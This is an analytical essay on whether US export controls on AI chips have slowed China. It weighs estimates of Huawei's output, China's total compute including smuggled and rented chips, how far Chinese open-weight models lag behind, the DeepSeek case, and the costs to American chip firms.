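Judgments of the chipmaking controls depend on whether an evaluator looks at the best chip China can make or at how many it can make. Huawei and SMIC produced a 7-nanometer chip in 2023, less than a year after the October 2022 rule. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* calls this a breakthrough but says it was unrealistic to expect the controls to prevent such chips indefinitely, because factories could make them with unrestricted equipment.

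Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing, compares how densely the factories can pack transistors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Since each generation roughly doubles the density, SMIC is one generation behind by this measure. McGuire counted three, so comparisons in generations need to define the term.

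### China without the controls

To measure the effect of the controls, an evaluator would need to know what China would have bought and built without them. The simplest approach is to assume that China would have kept its earlier share of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce chips equivalent to 23 million H100s in 2026. Chinese buyers would have received the equivalent of 4.8 million H100s at China's 2022 share of 21 percent, or 3 million at its 2024 share of 13 percent. Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce about 880,000.

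This projection probably exaggerates what China lost. American companies increased their spending on chips faster than Chinese companies did, so China's share of Nvidia's sales might have fallen anyway. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, although a chip shortage may be part of the reason. Beijing also turned away chips that Washington had approved, and might have done so without the controls. Even half of the 13 percent share, however, would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 1.7 times Huawei's output.

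Another approach is to check whether a group that the controls did not affect changed in the same way. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese software developers with American ones around the dates of major US policy decisions. They counted how often developers "forked" open-source language model projects, or copied them in order to change them. Forks of Chinese projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. Chinese researchers also focused more on methods that save computing power after 2022.

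The two groups differ by about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. Jin and colleagues call this consistent with a response to the controls, and the data support little more than that. Chinese open models were also improving quickly in these years, which would have attracted developers anyway, and China's government was already promoting open-source software in the five-year plan that began in 2021.

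Researchers can also estimate chip output from the supply of a scarce input. If they know roughly how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei can get, they can calculate how many AI chips it can finish, and then estimate how many it could finish with unlimited foreign memory. This method explains more about why output is low than projecting past sales does, but it depends on estimates of smuggling and of Chinese factories' defect rates.

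### Counting China's computing power

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) is one of the few attempts to count China's chips from every source. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, converted each type of chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed for 8-bit calculations by the H100's. The H20 is about 15 percent as fast as an H100, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as 224,000 H100s.

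| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 175,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 1,151,500 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 540,000 |
| Used remotely, mostly rented | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 3 million |

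The figures for legal imports are the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. Huawei's chips make up more than three quarters of the Chinese-made total. Its unit counts are reasonably well known, but how well the chips perform in practice is not.

The figure for smuggled chips combines CNAS's median of 140,000 for 2024 with ChinaTalk's median of 312,000 for 2025. To get the second number, Zakaria gave each uncertain input a range, had a computer draw values from those ranges 200,000 times, and took the middle result. News of the Super Micro smuggling case alone raised the 2025 median by 30 percent, from 240,000.

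Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling through 2025 is higher, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Using that median would raise ChinaTalk's total to about 3 million.

Chips that Chinese companies use remotely are the largest and least certain part of the estimate. Zakaria started with known data centers, including one in the Malaysian state of Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, then multiplied the result to allow for ones nobody has found. The multiplier is essentially a guess. All four major American cloud providers declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies.

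If every other part stays at its central estimate, raising the estimate of remote chips from the bottom of its range to the top increases the total from 2.4 million to 3.6 million. Doing the same for smuggled chips increases it from 2.6 million to 3.7 million. The choice of whether to count remote chips at all has the largest effect, because the total without them is 1.8 million.

One reason to count them separately is that the November 2026 rule may force some operators to cut off their Chinese customers. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies probably can't use these chips for large-scale training because sending data that far takes too long. A reader reasonably objected that the delay shouldn't matter much, because during training the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data center, and an engineer can start the job from Beijing. The reader thought Chinese rules against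 sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

ChinaTalk's overall range is also too wide for its stated 90 percent confidence. ChinaTalk added the four low figures to get the bottom of the range and the four high figures to get the top, but all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is closer to 2.2 to 4.0 million.

In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished, but Corvino warned that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

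A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese official's claim that the country had 1,590,000 petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The claimed total equals about 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only about 800,000 if the official meant 8-bit operations.

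### Growing total, shrinking share

China's share of the world's AI computing power also depends on what the researcher counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to estimate that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the US. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, which includes smuggled chips and chips used remotely, is 14 percent of a world total of 20 million. These figures are compatible, and each side of the argument can cite the one that suits it.

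The trend in China's share of the world's AI computing power is clearer than its current level. ChinaTalk's count mostly covers chips from before 2026. Adding Huawei's estimated 2026 output and about 80,000 H200s would bring China to around 3.8 million H100-equivalents, a rise of a third. But Nvidia's 2026 production alone would more than double the world total. To keep a 14 percent share, China would have needed to smuggle or rent more than 2 million additional H100-equivalents in a single year, which is more than ChinaTalk found it had smuggled and rented in all earlier years combined. So China's computing power is almost certainly growing while its share shrinks. Officials who wanted "as large of a lead as possible" would call that a success, while those who wanted to stop China's progress would call it a failure.

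### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so their combined computing power will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. In November, Epoch AI calculated that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

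Huawei expected to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, 60 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). The company admitted in September that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 production by where the memory comes from:

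| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type that Chinese factories can make in volume |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore need foreign memory, and half use memory slower than HBM. The stockpile also explains why the December 2024 control on HBM seemed to do so little at first. Before it took effect, Chinese firms had bought more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects the stacks to run out in 2026, so an assessment of the control a year after it began would have measured the effect of the stockpile.

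The design of the new chips is further evidence of a shortage. The 950 has two processor dies of about 400 square millimeters each, while the older 910C has two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller because TSMC had produced many of the 910C's, whereas the 950 depends on SMIC, whose large dies have too many defects. By these conversions, a 950 equals about half an H100 and a 910C about three quarters. Huawei probably wouldn't have replaced the 910C with a slower chip if it had free access to TSMC.

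The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. If the memory came from a Chinese factory, the control is weakening sooner than expected. If it came from a stockpile or smugglers, Huawei still depends on foreign suppliers.

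CFR, where McGuire works, had earlier reached a similar conclusion about Huawei in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The paper assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, and found that Huawei would still have only 4 percent of Nvidia's computing output in 2026. The paper called these assumptions "very aggressive" because the 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI now considers 800,000 the most likely number. Forecasters had badly underestimated Huawei's production, but Nvidia was so far ahead that correcting the error hardly changed the comparison.

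The gap is much smaller in memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit calculations but reads its memory only twice as fast. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the history of Nvidia's own chips, whose memory bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years while their 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4. At those rates, a company four years behind would trail by a factor of seven in calculation speed and a little over two in memory bandwidth. Comparisons of processing power therefore make Huawei look weakest at training models and exaggerate its disadvantage in running finished ones.

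Epoch AI also tested assumptions favorable to Huawei. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, it would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output that year. If Chinese memory production expanded very rapidly, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. These forecasts depend on the controls staying in place and on Nvidia's plans, and companies often miss target dates for chips they have only announced.

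### How far behind are Chinese models?

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high.

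On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. A measurement taken just after a Chinese release will therefore show a smaller lag than one taken just before.

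Other tests give longer lags:

- Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. It compares the gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
- For cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported for Epoch AI in October that the best open model, China's GLM-5.3, scored about where closed models had been six or seven months before.
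- Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, tested open models on hacking tasks and simulated networks. It put them four to seven months behind, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.
- *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

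The last result suggests that some open models do well on public tests partly because their developers prepared for those tests. The lag on private tests probably better reflects how the models handle unfamiliar work, though that result is older and comes from only eight tests.

All of these measures compare China and the US indirectly, which works because the best open models are currently Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But a Chinese company could be keeping a stronger model closed, and American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka notes.

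Raschka's figures put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind the leading closed models, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Amazon can buy any chip Nvidia sells, so a chip shortage can't explain Ergo's lag, and it is risky to assume that the controls explain all of Kimi's.

### Why a small lag can exist with a large chip gap

Training one model takes only a small part of a country's total computing power, which is spread over many companies and uses. At 40 percent of full speed, a hundred thousand H100s would reach the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month. Those chips are less than 4 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power. A model that needed ten times as many operations would take the same chips nearly ten months, or it would take a million H100-equivalents about a month. Chinese companies would then have to pool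 their chips or wait, so the shortage may affect the leading models more as training runs grow.

It also costs less to follow other AI companies than to lead them, because a company that starts later can use published methods, avoid experiments that failed elsewhere and train on the answers of stronger models. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls quickly too. Jin and colleagues cite a finding by Stanford University's AI Index that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months.

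The chip gap probably matters more after training, when companies need chips to serve customers and test new ideas. A Chinese lab may match an American model in four months and still be unable to serve as many users. Chinese AI firms' low revenue fits this explanation, but competition and low prices in China could also be the cause. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that whether open models keep up depends more on economics than on ability, and that closed labs may pull ahead by learning directly from their users. If so, a shortage of chips for serving users could eventually limit the quality of the models.

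### Two readings of DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and both critics and supporters of the controls have used it as evidence.

The critics argue that R1 came close to the best American models despite more than two years of restrictions. By Raschka's measure, it was 130 days behind at release. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* found that DeepSeek's earlier V3 scored 94.1 on a combination of four tests, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out seven months before V3. Scarcity may even have helped DeepSeek by pushing it to find methods that needed fewer chips. Jin and colleagues present its models partly as an example of such adaptation.

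Supporters answer that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, so its success exposed the loophole in the October 2022 limits and does not prove that a company can build such models without advanced chips. They can also point to DeepSeek's next model, R2. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train it on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

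The supporters have the better explanation of R1, but the critics can ask why the lag has not grown since BIS restricted the H800. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and K3.1 Pro was 64, both shorter lags than R1's. Supporters could reply that Chinese companies still had old H800s, legal H20s, smuggled chips and rented ones. That is plausible, but if supporters attribute every good Chinese model to a loophole and count every weak one as a success, no result could count against the controls. To make their claim testable, they would need to say in advance how far behind they expect Chinese models to fall once a particular loophole closes.

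Sources disagree even about when the lag was smallest. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, but Raschka's figures show smaller gaps both before and after. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model from July 2024, was only 71 days behind.

### What the controls cost American firms

The best-known study of costs was published in April 2024 by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They tracked the business relationships, finances and share prices of American firms with Chinese customers that had become subject to the controls. According to CSIS's summary, the American firms ended relationships with the restricted customers, became less willing to deal with other Chinese companies, and did not find replacement customers in allied countries. Their revenue, profits, bank credit and employment fell, while the restricted Chinese firms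 formed new relationships with domestic suppliers.

The firms' shares fell 2.5 percent, and the loss lasted at least 20 days. CSIS puts the total loss at $130 billion and links it to semiconductor firms and the October 2022 announcement. But a 2.5 percent fall equals $130 billion only if the firms were worth $5.2 trillion beforehand, about 17 times Nvidia's value that month and far more than the value of the whole American chip industry. The total must include other kinds of supplier, and probably earlier rounds of controls, so it is a poor estimate of what the October 2022 rule cost chip companies.

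Share prices also reflect what investors expected rather than what happened. An index of the 30 largest US-listed chip companies fell 8 percent after the October 2022 announcement and 3 percent after the 2023 update, but recovered both times. Those falls also include the effects of anything else that moved chip shares on the same days.

CSIS worries about a "death spiral," in which lost sales leave a firm with less to spend on research and factories, so its products get worse and it loses more sales. The danger is real in principle because American firms sold so many chips to China. In 2022, China bought 31.4 percent of the world's semiconductors, and American firms made 53.4 percent of those sales, or about a sixth of the world market. But the New York Fed's economists found that the affected firms' capital spending had stayed stable. Nvidia's research budget is also in no obvious danger,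 because the company has grown elsewhere. Smaller firms with fewer other customers could be more vulnerable, and industry averages would hide their losses.

Some of CSIS's other evidence is weaker. CSIS suggests that a Chinese ban on certain sales of Micron's memory chips probably contributed to a 49 percent fall in Micron's revenue in its 2023 fiscal year. But China announced the ban in May 2023, when that fiscal year had only about three months left, so most of the fall must have had other causes. CSIS also cites a small drop in US exports of chipmaking equipment to China, from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023. US exports are a bad measure of American toolmakers' sales now that these companies ship so much from other countries.

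A full account would also include any gains to American AI companies, which may earn more because their Chinese competitors pay more for computing power. No study has compared such gains with the chipmakers' losses.

### Who judges, and what they can't see

Many assessments of the controls are written or funded by people or organizations with a stake in the answer, as with McGuire's testimony and Reinsch's study. *Collateral Damage* mentions that lost sales to Huawei might cost Qualcomm over $10 billion in revenue in 2024, and Qualcomm is one of CSIS's larger corporate donors. The New York Fed's economists and university researchers such as Jin and colleagues have less obvious interests, but they have mostly studied side effects, such as those on share prices and open-source software, for which public data exist.

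The estimates are also less independent than they seem. ChinaTalk takes many of its chip counts and conversions from Epoch AI, so when their totals are similar, it is partly because they share these inputs.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the chip rules in December 2024 in *Export Controls: Commerce Implemented Advanced Semiconductor Rules and Took Steps to Address Compliance Challenges*. Auditors can check whether BIS issued its rules properly and helped companies follow them, but a well-administered rule may still not have slowed China.

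License records would be more useful, but the 2018 export control law makes them largely confidential. Outsiders know that a chip needs a license, but not how many licenses BIS has granted, for how many chips, or to whom. Details only occasionally become public, as when the House Select Committee published one toolmaker's record of applications to supply SMIC. BIS could release totals by product and quarter, after a delay, without naming customers. Researchers could then separate the effect of a rule from the effect of how readily BIS grants licenses under it.

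Data on renting would narrow the widest range in ChinaTalk's estimate. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. ChinaTalk wants the government to put such a requirement into force, and wants Nvidia to report who is using its chips in the Southeast Asian data centers of smaller cloud companies. The November 2026 rule will give BIS some of this information through license applications, but the public will see it only if BIS publishes totals. To replace Huawei's own performance figures with measurements, independent engineers could run the same training job on a Huawei Ascend system and an Nvidia one.

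Evaluators could also write down their predictions before the results are in. Epoch AI, for example, expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made HBM. If Huawei's output instead reached 5 percent in 2027, a teardown of its chips could show where the memory came from. Memory from a Chinese factory would mean that China had replaced the restricted product sooner than expected, while memory from Samsung or SK Hynix would point to smuggling or a larger stockpile.
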